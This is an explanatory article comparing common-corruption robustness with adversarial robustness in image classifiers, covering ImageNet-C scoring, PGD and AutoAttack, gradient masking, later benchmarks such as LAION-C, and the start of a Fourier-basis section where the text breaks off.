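# Robustness to common corruptions and Fourier-basis perturbations, and how it differs from adversarial robustness

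## What corruption robustness and adversarial robustness measure

An image classifier takes in an image and outputs one label from a fixed list. It is robust if it still gives the right label after the image has been altered. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a panda, and two altered copies are made. The first copy has fog added. Anyone would notice the fog and most people would still see a panda, but the classifier may or may not output "panda". The second copy has a change to its pixels that is computed for that particular classifier and is too small to see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, computed such a change for a panda photograph, and their network labelled the result "indri", a kind of lemur. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the length of the whole change was 0.024, about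 the same as moving one colour value of one pixel by six of its 255 steps.

Common corruptions are image changes, such as fog, noise, blur, snow or compression, that are generated without reference to the classifier. An image of a panda altered so that a classifier labels it a lemur is an adversarial example. Researchers score classifiers on both, using different mathematical definitions of robustness.

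### An average and a minimum

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, set the two definitions side by side. Write $f$ for the classifier and $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution that supplies images $x$ with their correct labels $y$. Clean accuracy is $\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x)=y)$, which in practice means the share of unmodified test images that the classifier gets right. Now let $C$ be a set of corruption functions, each weighted by roughly how often it occurs in the world. Corruption robustness is

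$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(c(x))=y)\,\big].$$

Corruption robustness is a classifier's average accuracy on randomly drawn images under randomly drawn corruptions. The ImageNet-C benchmark approximates this average with 15 kinds of corruption at five severities. The corruptions are not chosen to make the classifier fail, so a very damaging fog cloud counts for no more than its share of the average.

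For adversarial robustness they print

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}(f(x+\delta)=y),$$

where $\delta$ is a change added to the pixels and $b$ is a small budget that limits its size. The minimum stands outside the probability, and that placement matters. Read literally, the attacker picks a single pattern $\delta$, adds the same pattern to every image in the distribution, and looks for the pattern that does the most damage overall. Most of the literature measures something harsher, in which the attacker picks a new $\delta$ for each image:

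$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\mathbf{1}\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\Big].$$

The bracket equals 1 if the classifier is right under every allowed change to that image, and 0 if any of them makes it wrong. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) call this per-image quantity robust accuracy in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers.

For example, suppose there are two test images and two allowed patterns, one of which makes the classifier fail only on the first image and the other only on the second. Accuracy falls to 50% if the attacker must use the same pattern on both images, and to zero if the attacker can choose a pattern for each image. Accuracy can never be higher under per-image choice, because the attacker can always choose the same pattern for every image.

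### What counts as small

Both formulas measure the size of a perturbation $\delta$, usually with one of two norms. The $\ell_2$ norm is ordinary length, $\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_i\delta_i^2}$, taken over all the colour values in the image. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single colour value, $\|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$. The perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ is the maximum size of the attacker's perturbation in the chosen norm.

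On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, Croce and colleagues set the limit on perturbations at $\varepsilon=8/255$ for $\ell_\infty$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$ for $\ell_2$. For ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, they set the $\ell_\infty$ limit at $4/255$. A CIFAR-10 image has $32\times32\times3=3072$ colour values. Under the $\ell_\infty$ limit, an attacker can change every value by up to eight steps out of 255, which gives an $\ell_2$ length of about 1.74, well over the $\ell_2$ limit. Under the $\ell_2$ limit, an attacker who changes all the values equally can move each by only about two steps, but one who changes a single value can move it by half its full range, which the $\ell_\infty$ limit forbids. Because each limit allows changes that the other forbids, a defence that works in one norm may fail in the other. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner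 (2018) note in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that training only on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gives limited protection under other measures of distance.

Researchers choose these budgets so that no allowed change should alter the true label. This fails if the budget is too large. For example, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any photograph into a uniform grey rectangle, and no classifier could recover the label. Most common corruptions lie far outside the standard budgets. A foggy image is far from the clean one in either norm, but it keeps its label because people can still recognise the objects in it.

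### Searching for the worst case

Corruption robustness is easy to measure in principle, by corrupting the test images, running the classifier and counting its errors. Adversarial robustness is harder to measure because finding the exact minimum in the adversarial formula is NP-hard even for a single-layer network, as Croce and colleagues point out. In practice, researchers run an attack instead. The most widely used has been projected gradient descent (PGD), the basis of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). PGD needs full access to the network (the "white-box" setting) and a loss function $\ell$, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, PGD runs as follows.

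1. Start from the clean image plus a random change within the budget.
2. Hold the network's weights fixed and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The gradient gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small move raises the loss.
3. Move every colour value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Project back into the allowed set: wherever a value has strayed more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, pull it back to the limit, and keep it between 0 and 1.
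5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then check the label.

As one line, with $\Pi_\Delta$ for the projection onto the allowed set $\Delta$,

$$\delta^{(t+1)}=\Pi_\Delta\big[\delta^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_\delta\,\ell(x+\delta^{(t)},y;\theta)\big],$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights. The $\ell_2$ version steps along the gradient scaled to unit length, and shrinks the change back to length $\varepsilon$ when it grows too long. A single step of size $\varepsilon$ from the clean image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), an older and cheaper attack.

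Measured adversarial accuracy depends considerably on how hard the attack searches for a perturbation that fools the network. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to resist attack and tested it against perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel value. It classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under twenty-step PGD. The last three figures are upper bounds on the true robust accuracy, because an attack can fail to find a perturbation that works.

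Many published defences turned out to have scores that overstated their robustness. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attributed this partly to PGD's fixed step size and usual loss, and built AutoAttack, which needs no tuning. It runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the network still classifies correctly after the earlier ones. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different losses. The third looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the network mislabel it. The fourth, Square Attack, is a "black-box" attack, which uses the network's outputs but not its gradients. On more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, AutoAttack lowered the accuracy of 13 by over 10%. RobustBench adopted it as its standard test.

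AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues describe a case in which a paper had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. AutoAttack lowered this to 18.5%, and running Square Attack with thirty restarts instead of one lowered it to 7.4%.

### Training against the worst case and against noise

The same split between a maximum and an average runs through the two best-known ways of training for robustness. Adversarial training solves

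$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\Big].$$

The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the clean ones. In each round, the trainer runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images. Mądry and colleagues used seven steps on CIFAR-10. The method lowered clean accuracy from the 95.2% their network design reached with normal training to the 87.3% above.

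Gaussian augmentation replaces the maximum with an expectation. The trainer adds an independent random number to each colour value, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and minimises the average loss

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[\ell(x+\delta,y;\theta)\big].$$

Training on Gaussian noise requires no attack, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training, but it also gives a weaker guarantee. In an image with $d$ colour values, nearly all such noise has a length close to $\sigma\sqrt{d}$. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) explains that the training therefore averages over the surface of a sphere around each image and guarantees nothing about the inside. In the paper's experiments, a network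 trained only on noisy images with $\sigma=0.05$ had its lowest loss at almost exactly that noise level and did worse when the noise was weaker. Leaving half the training images clean largely fixed this. Gaussian noise is also one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, so a gain on that benchmark may partly come from training on a corruption it includes.

### Gradient masking

Some networks resist PGD only because of gradient masking, which means that errors exist near the input but following the gradient does not lead to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a leading 2018 machine-learning conference that were said to be robust to white-box attacks, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

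Masking can arise without anyone intending it. Let $z_i$ be the raw score (the logit) that a network gives to class $i$, and $p_i$ the probability computed from those scores. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the image is

$$(p_y-1)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i.$$

If the network is extremely confident, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other $p_i$ is close to 0, so each term in the gradient is so small that computer arithmetic rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein found a CIFAR-10 model with this problem. Dividing all its logits by a constant restored the gradients without changing any predicted labels, and revealed a much lower robust accuracy.

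Athalye and colleagues list several warning signs: a black-box attack beats a white-box one, a single-step attack beats a multi-step one, or random sampling finds errors that a gradient-based attack missed. Accuracy under random noise is another check, since measuring it requires no gradients. Ford and colleagues tested several of these failed defences on images with Gaussian noise and saw no improvement there either.

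### The error set and three meanings of "distinct"

Ford and colleagues also supply a way to put both kinds of robustness into one picture. Let the error set $E$ be all the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, on the assumption that altering an image does not alter its correct label. Write $p$ for the distribution of clean images and $q$ for some corrupted version of it. Then

$$\text{corruption robustness}=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim q}[x\notin E],\qquad \text{adversarial robustness}=\mathbb{P}_{x\sim p}[d(x,E)>\varepsilon],$$

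where $d(x,E)$ is the distance from $x$ to the nearest error. Corruption robustness depends on how much of the corrupted distribution falls inside the error set, and adversarial robustness on how far that set lies from clean images.

In the weakest sense, calling corruption robustness a "distinct axis" from adversarial robustness means only that the two are different quantities, which is clear from their formulas. A model's errors could lie in very thin sheets that pass close to every clean image but contain almost no foggy ones, making the model robust to fog but not to adversarial perturbations. The reverse would hold if the errors included all the foggy images but stayed well away from the clean ones. For Gaussian noise, geometry ties the two quantities more closely together. Article 15 of the EU AI Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, makes a similar distinction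 for high-risk systems. Its fourth paragraph requires them to be as resilient as possible to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" in the system or its environment. Its fifth paragraph covers attacks by unauthorised third parties and lists adversarial examples among the vulnerabilities that technical measures should address where appropriate.

A stronger claim is that some training method or network design can change one score without changing the other. Only experiments can show this. Kireev and colleagues report that the most adversarially robust of their networks was not the best on common corruptions, so the two scores need not be highest in the same network. More recently, *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) describes vision transformers, a common type of image network, with an internal bottleneck of adjustable width. As the bottleneck narrowed,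 accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10 images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, and clean accuracy also fell, while adversarial robustness stayed low throughout. Because adversarial robustness had little room to fall, the result would be more convincing with networks that had more of it to begin with.

Saying that the two kinds of robustness differ can also mean that their scores are uncorrelated across models, so a classifier's robust accuracy doesn't help predict its accuracy on images with fog or blur. This could be false even if the claim about training is true, since a few methods may raise one score without raising the other while most raise both. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers on RobustBench, Croce and colleagues found that higher robust accuracy went with higher accuracy on corrupted images. But clean accuracy often rose too, and a classifier that recognises objects better in general will tend to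 do better on corrupted images whether or not it resists an attacker.

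## How ImageNet-C is built and scored, and what its scores predict

Hendrycks and Dietterich gave ImageNet-C two scores to separate robustness to corruption from general accuracy. One compares a model's errors on corrupted images with those of an older model. The other makes the same comparison after subtracting each model's errors on clean images. Models can rank differently under the two scores, and either ranking can differ from the one based on plain average accuracy.

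### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by applying 15 corruptions, each at five severities, to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. This gives 75 altered copies of every image, or 3.75 million test images. The corruptions fall into four groups.

- Noise: Gaussian noise imitates a camera sensor in low light. Shot noise comes from the fact that light arrives in discrete units. Impulse noise scatters extreme colour values over the image, as bit errors can.
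- Blur: Defocus blur imitates a lens that is out of focus, and glass blur imitates a frosted window. Motion blur appears when the camera moves quickly, and zoom blur when it moves quickly towards the object.
- Weather: Snow and fog partly hide the object, frost covers the lens with ice crystals, and brightness imitates changes in daylight.
- Digital: Contrast changes the gap between light and dark areas. Elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions. Pixelation results from enlarging a low-resolution image, and JPEG compression leaves artefacts of its own.

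The mildest severity can be hard to notice, and the strongest can nearly destroy the image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also varied the corruptions within a severity level where they could, for instance by giving each image its own fog cloud. The benchmark weights all 15 types equally, although JPEG compression affects images from most cameras far more often than frost does.

Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions, because the score would then overstate a network's robustness. They ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They allow any other training images, other distortions such as uniform noise, and the usual cropping and mirroring.

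The benchmark has four extra corruptions, one per group, that researchers can use to choose settings while they develop a method. Speckle noise is stronger where the pixel is brighter. Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturation makes colours stronger or weaker.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same kinds of corruption to the CIFAR-10 test images. Because these images are small, a research group can train hundreds of networks and test them all on CIFAR-10-C. Doing the same with ImageNet would take a great deal of compute.

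### ImageNet-P and changes of answer

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, measures whether a classifier keeps its answer while an image changes slightly. Each test item is a sequence of more than 30 frames. In a translation sequence, the picture slides sideways one pixel at a time. There are ten kinds of sequence in all, among them snow, brightness, rotation, tilt and scale. For $m$ sequences of $n$ frames, with $x_j^{(i)}$ for frame $j$ of sequence $i$, the flip probability of a classifier $f$ is

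$$\mathrm{FP}^f=\frac{1}{m(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=2}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big\{f(x_j^{(i)})\neq f(x_{j-1}^{(i)})\big\}.$$

The flip probability is the share of adjacent frame pairs on which the classifier changes its answer. Frames in noise sequences do not build on one another, so the formula compares each with the clean first frame instead. ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, has a flip probability of 15.6% on the scale sequences, so it changes its answer about once every six frames as the object slowly changes size.

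The formula does not use the correct label, so a classifier that gives the same wrong answer throughout gets zero, the best possible score. ImageNet-P and ImageNet-C can therefore rank models differently. The older VGG-19 had a worse mCE than ResNet-18 on ImageNet-C (88.9 against 84.7) but was more stable on ImageNet-P. Hendrycks and Dietterich also tested adversarial logit pairing, an adversarial defence that later attacks had broken. It still cut the average flip probability by 41% on a small version of ImageNet-P.

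### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let $E^f_{s,c}$ be the share of images that classifier $f$ gets wrong under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The corruption error adds this up over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^f_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}.$$

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the mean of the 15 corruption errors, and lower is better. Papers usually multiply it by 100, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition. A model's error on each corruption is divided by AlexNet's because some corruptions are much harder than others. AlexNet gets 92.3% of images wrong under impulse noise but only 56.5% under brightness changes.

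The relative corruption error first subtracts the error on clean images, $E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}$, so that it measures how much accuracy a model loses:

$$\text{Relative }\mathrm{CE}^f_c=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^f_{s,c}-E^f_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{s,c}-E^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}_{\mathrm{clean}}\big)}.$$

Its mean over the 15 corruptions is the relative mCE. Hendrycks and Dietterich computed both scores for a series of networks trained on clean images:

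| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 |

ResNet-50, a 50-layer network from 2015, is much better than AlexNet on mCE but slightly worse on relative mCE. Under Gaussian noise, for example, AlexNet's error rises 45 points, from 43.5% on clean images to 88.6%. ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80, so its error under the same noise is lower, at about 71%, but that is a rise of 47 points from 23.9% on clean images.

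Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that from AlexNet to ResNet "corruption robustness in itself has barely changed". That conclusion depends on measuring the loss of accuracy in percentage points. AlexNet gets nearly half of clean images wrong, so it has less accuracy to lose, and it loses most of it under the harder corruptions. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, AlexNet's accuracy is about 21% and ResNet-50's is about 39%, according to the published figures. Robustness improved considerably when measured as the share of clean accuracy retained, which is 37% for AlexNet and 51% for ResNet-50.

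The later networks in the table improved on both scores. DenseNet-121 makes more errors than ResNet-50 on clean images but fewer on corrupted ones, so better recognition of clean images cannot explain its advantage on corrupted ones.

### A model can gain accuracy while its mCE gets worse

mCE can also disagree with average accuracy on the very same corrupted images. Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019), in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, compared a standard CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network had the higher average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, 81.0% against 77.3%, but its mCE was 108, against 100 for the standard model. Yin and colleagues used the standard model as the baseline here instead of AlexNet. Their 15 corruptions also differ a little from the official ones, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place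 of Gaussian noise and frost.

Three of the corruptions explain most of the disagreement:

| Corruption | Error, standard model (%) | Error, adversarially trained (%) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 5.1 | 13.0 | 2.55 |
| Fog | 10.0 | 27.4 | 2.73 |
| Glass blur | 43.2 | 19.8 | 0.46 |

Over brightness and glass blur alone, the average error falls from 24.2% to 16.4%, but the average of the two ratios is 1.51, which would give an mCE of 151. The 7.9-point rise in brightness error outweighs the 23.4-point fall in glass blur error because the standard model made so few errors on brightness that 7.9 more points multiplied its error by two and a half. An improvement can lower a ratio by at most 1, since the ratio cannot go below zero, but a deterioration can raise it by any amount.

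The adversarially trained network in fact made fewer errors on eight of the 15 corruptions. Without brightness and fog, its mCE would be about 84. (Fog alters an image mainly at low spatial frequencies, where adversarial training tends to make networks more fragile.)

Hendrycks and Dietterich write that any baseline can be used for the division, but in this case whichever network is not the baseline looks worse. If the adversarially trained network is the baseline and scores 100, the same error rates give the standard model an mCE of 120.

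As a baseline, AlexNet weights the corruptions more evenly because its error is high on all 15, ranging from 56.5% to 92.3%. No corruption gets more than about 1.6 times the weight of another. The errors of Yin and colleagues' standard model range from 5.1% to 45.7%, so its weights differ by up to a factor of nine. An mCE on CIFAR-10-C therefore means little unless the paper also names the baseline and gives the accuracy on each corruption. In the same experiments, a network trained with Gaussian augmentation and one that received only low-pass filtered images had almost identical average accuracies, 82.9% and 83.0%, but their mCEs were 98 and 89.

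### The effect of the file format

Most of the released ImageNet-C images contain light JPEG compression as well as the labeled corruption, because Hendrycks and Dietterich saved them as JPEGs, as their paper mentions. Ford and colleagues found that this compression can greatly reduce accuracy. They trained an Inception v3 network with Gaussian augmentation and tested it on the most severe Gaussian noise. When they added the noise in memory and passed the images straight to the network, it classified 57% correctly. On the released JPEG files with the same corruption, it classified 10% correctly. A person can hardly see the difference between the two versions, but on one photograph the network's answer changed from "space shuttle", with 99% confidence, to "submarine", with 52%.

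A standard Inception v3 was much less sensitive to the format. Averaged over the five severities of Gaussian noise, its accuracy was 40.3% on images corrupted in memory and 36.6% on the JPEG files, while the accuracy of the network trained on noise fell from 67.5% to 40.3%. A likely reason is that the noise-trained network had learned to handle noise that is independent from one pixel to the next, and JPEG compression removes that independence by working on small blocks of pixels. If so, most of what the network had learned applied to one exact kind of noise and not to noisy photographs in general.

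The format can also change which network scores higher. With the mildest fog, the standard network beat the one trained on noise by 67.3% to 65.1% when the fog was applied in memory, but lost by 61.3% to 62.9% on the JPEG files. CIFAR-10-C does not have this problem because it is distributed as uncompressed arrays. ImageNet-C scores from papers that generated the corruptions in memory, as Yin and colleagues did, are not comparable with scores on the released files.

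### Training on something similar to the test

The rule against training on the test corruptions covers only those exact corruptions, so a researcher can follow it while training on very similar ones. Yin and colleagues trained networks on all but one corruption and tested each on the one left out. The network tested on Gaussian blur reached 94.5% accuracy, compared with 72.7% for the standard model, but it had trained on defocus, glass and zoom blur. On fog, accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 90.6%, though there was also less room for improvement.

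Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked how much of the reported progress on ImageNet-C comes from this kind of similarity. In a small first experiment, they trained some CIFAR-10 networks on images with geometric changes, such as shifts, and others on images with colour changes. They then tested the networks on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained with geometric changes did much better than the baseline, while those trained with colour changes did no better. The training procedure overlaid several altered copies of each image, and overlaying shifted copies of a photograph makes it look blurred.

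To measure similarity, Mintun and colleagues took a network trained in the ordinary way and used its last hidden layer as a description of an image. Write $h(x)$ for this list of numbers. An image change $t$, such as a blur or a shift, then has the description

$$\phi(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[h(t(x))-h(x)\big],$$

which is the average shift that it causes in the network's internal description of an image. Two changes count as similar if they shift it in a similar way, even if the pixels look quite different. The distance from a training scheme $p_a$ to a test corruption $p_c$ is

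$$d(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in A}\big\|\phi(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[\phi(c)]\big\|,$$

where $A$ is a sample of 100,000 image changes drawn from the training scheme. They call this the minimal sample distance.

Mintun and colleagues justified using the minimum, instead of the more obvious distance between averages, by training networks on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur and testing them on impulse noise. As the share of impulse noise in the training mixture shrank, the distance between the averages grew steadily, but the error stayed low until the share was almost zero. A network apparently needs only a few examples of a corruption to learn to handle it, so it matters whether the training scheme ever comes close to the corruption, and the minimum, unlike the distance between averages, measures this.

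They then trained a CIFAR-10 network on each of 512 schemes, one for each subset of nine basic image changes. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so schemes closer to a corruption generally led to fewer errors on it. For brightness, distance and error were only weakly related. Some of the similarities are hard to guess from the names. Solarising an image (inverting its brightest areas) helps against impulse noise because both add stray bright pixels. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, comes close to glass blur, which shuffles pixels at random.

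### A new set of corruptions

These correlations suggest that a method could score well on ImageNet-C because its training images happen to resemble the test images, and then do poorly on other corruptions. To check, Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions, including warps, colour distortions and several kinds of noise, and built ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ from the ten that were least similar to those in ImageNet-C. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training would have about the same error rate on both sets. They fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed, so they could not have picked corruptions to make a particular method look bad.

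Every augmentation method tested did worse on it than on ImageNet-C. The table gives error rates for ResNet-50 networks, with all corruptions applied in memory.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C (%) | Error on ImageNet-$\overline{\text{C}}$ (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
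| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian and AugMix, which overlays several altered copies of an image, have nearly the same error on ImageNet-C, about nine points lower than ordinary training. On the new corruptions, AugMix reduces error by 5.3 points and Patch Gaussian by 1.1. Their ImageNet-C scores did not predict this difference of about four points. Combining DeepAugment with AugMix reduces error by 17.1 points on ImageNet-C and 9.4 points on the new corruptions, but its creators trained that network with different settings, so the comparison with ordinary training is rougher.

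The drop seems to come from augmentation itself, not from the new set being harder for any network that does well on ImageNet-C. Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from their design or from extra training data instead of augmentation. Three did better on the new corruptions than on the old ones, one did about the same, and one was 1.1 points worse.

Improvements on the new set also vary widely between corruptions, which the averages don't show. DeepAugment with AugMix lowers the error on noise of a single spatial frequency from 79.0% to 48.0%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 74.3%. AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian owe nearly all of their remaining advantage to two of the ten corruptions. Without these two, their errors would be 57.3% and 57.2%, against 57.4% for ordinary training. A benchmark with a slightly different list of corruptions could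 therefore have shown almost no benefit from either method.

The similarity measure explains only part of this. It places one of the new noise corruptions far from impulse noise, though the two are conceptually similar, which Mintun and colleagues consider a possible failure of the measure. It also cannot explain why Stylized-ImageNet, which repaints training photographs in the styles of paintings, performed worse on the new set, since its images resemble none of the corruptions. The paper suggests that the method mainly helps against high-frequency corruptions, which the new set has fewer of.

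Mintun and colleagues recommend using some types of corruption for development and holding back others for the final test, as researchers do with images. They consider the four validation corruptions of ImageNet-C too similar to the 15 test corruptions for this purpose. For example, a method tuned on Gaussian blur will have an advantage on defocus blur.

It is less clear what a score on synthetic corruptions predicts about photographs corrupted when they are taken. Two studies, one by Rohan Taori and colleagues and one by Hendrycks with other co-authors, came to conflicting conclusions. Mintun and colleagues, who cite both, suggest that both could be right. If robustness carries over only between similar corruptions, the answer depends on which synthetic and real corruptions a study compares. They did not test this explanation on real photographs.

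### Models trained on images from the web

ImageNet-C originally tested networks on unfamiliar images because they were trained on ImageNet, where few photographs are blurred or noisy. More recent networks often train on hundreds of millions of images from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) report in *LAION-C* that they easily found images resembling all four groups of ImageNet-C corruptions in LAION-400M, a public collection of web images. If a network trained on such a collection does well on fog and blur, we can't tell from its ImageNet-C score whether it has become more robust or has just seen a lot of fog and blur.

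Li and colleagues responded with six distortions that they considered too strange to be common on the web:

- Mosaic rebuilds the image from tiles, each of them a small picture of something else with a matching average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and moves the colour channels apart.
- Vertical lines redraws the image as short, slightly bent line segments.
- Geometric shapes covers it with up to 1,000 overlapping squares, circles and stars.
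- Stickers pastes on up to 1,200 small patches of other photographs.
- Luminance checkerboard lightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

Each distortion has five strengths, as in ImageNet-C. Li and colleagues reduced the task to 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "chair", to make it feasible for human participants. Random guessing therefore has an accuracy of 6.25%. They had 19 people classify 11,400 images in a darkened laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each.

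The LAION-C paper gives two measurements as evidence that its images are less familiar than those in ImageNet-C. First, networks whose scores had levelled off on ImageNet-C still differed widely on LAION-C. Second, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares two collections of images by the features that a network extracts from them, was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. Neither measurement proves this, because a stronger distortion would make a test harder and move its images' features further from LAION's even if similar images were common on the web.

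Li and colleagues took a vision transformer pre-trained on two billion LAION images and trained it further on LAION-C's distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines, so the distorted images still contain enough information to identify most of the objects. The result also shows that training on the distortions would quickly spoil the benchmark, and Li and colleagues ask others not to do it except for analysis.

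The table gives the main results as percentages of images classified correctly. EVA-G is a large vision transformer, and GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro are general-purpose models that accept text and images.

| Distortion | EVA-G | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | ResNet-50 | Best human | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 48.8 | 42.8 | 34.9 | 28.0 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 53.6 | 45.4 | 37.0 | 18.8 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
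| Glitched | 70.8 | 65.1 | 46.2 | 20.8 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 97.2 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 23.4 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0 | 54.2 | 60.9 | 21.2 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 53.4 | 36.5 | 38.1 | 7.0 | 35.7 | 29.1 |
| Average of the six | 67.5 | 54.1 | 50.2 | 19.9 | 55.2 | 47.0 |

In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich called image classifiers "decidedly subhuman" on corrupted images. EVA-G later beat the best human observer by 12 points on average, though the best person still did better on mosaic, vertical lines and glitched images. EVA-G's advantage comes from the other three distortions, and at least on stickers, it may not come from recognising the object. At the highest strength, stickers cover over 90% of the object, and Li and colleagues think networks use whatever background is still visible. The networks and the people also tended to misclassify different images.

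EVA-G may be another network whose training resembled the test, this time by accident. It learned partly by filling in hidden parts of images, and Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason such networks cope well when something covers the object. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. BEiT-v2, which also trained on partly hidden images, did well on stickers, with 43.8%, but scored only 11.8% on geometric shapes.

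Li and colleagues gave GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro the list of 16 categories and asked for a one-word answer. Both models came close to or exceeded the human average but scored well below EVA-G, a specialised classifier. They date from 2024, so their scores don't represent current models. When GPT-4o misclassified images with stickers, it usually named something shown on the stickers. It similarly labelled a mosaic of a piece of fruit "butterfly" because many of the tiles seemed to show butterflies.

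ImageNet-C scores partly predicted how networks ranked on LAION-C's stranger distortions. Li and colleagues compared the rankings of 40 networks, all with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and found a Kendall's tau of 0.66 between the two benchmarks. This means that for about 83% of pairs, the network with the better ImageNet-C score also did better on LAION-C. Some of that agreement must come from general accuracy, since larger and better-trained networks tend to do well on both, and the comparison does not separate this from robustness to corruption. *Suppress and Diversify* (August 2026) still cites ImageNet-C as a standard test and describes data augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption robustness.

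## Testing a classifier one spatial frequency at a time

Fog brightens an image, lowers its contrast and adds a cloudy texture. When a classifier fails on foggy images, its ImageNet-C score does not show which of these changes caused the errors. Yin and colleagues used a much simpler disturbance, adding one pattern of regular stripes to every test image. They measured the error rate, then repeated the test with stripes of other widths and directions. The patterns come from the Fourier transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of waves.

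### An image as a sum of waves

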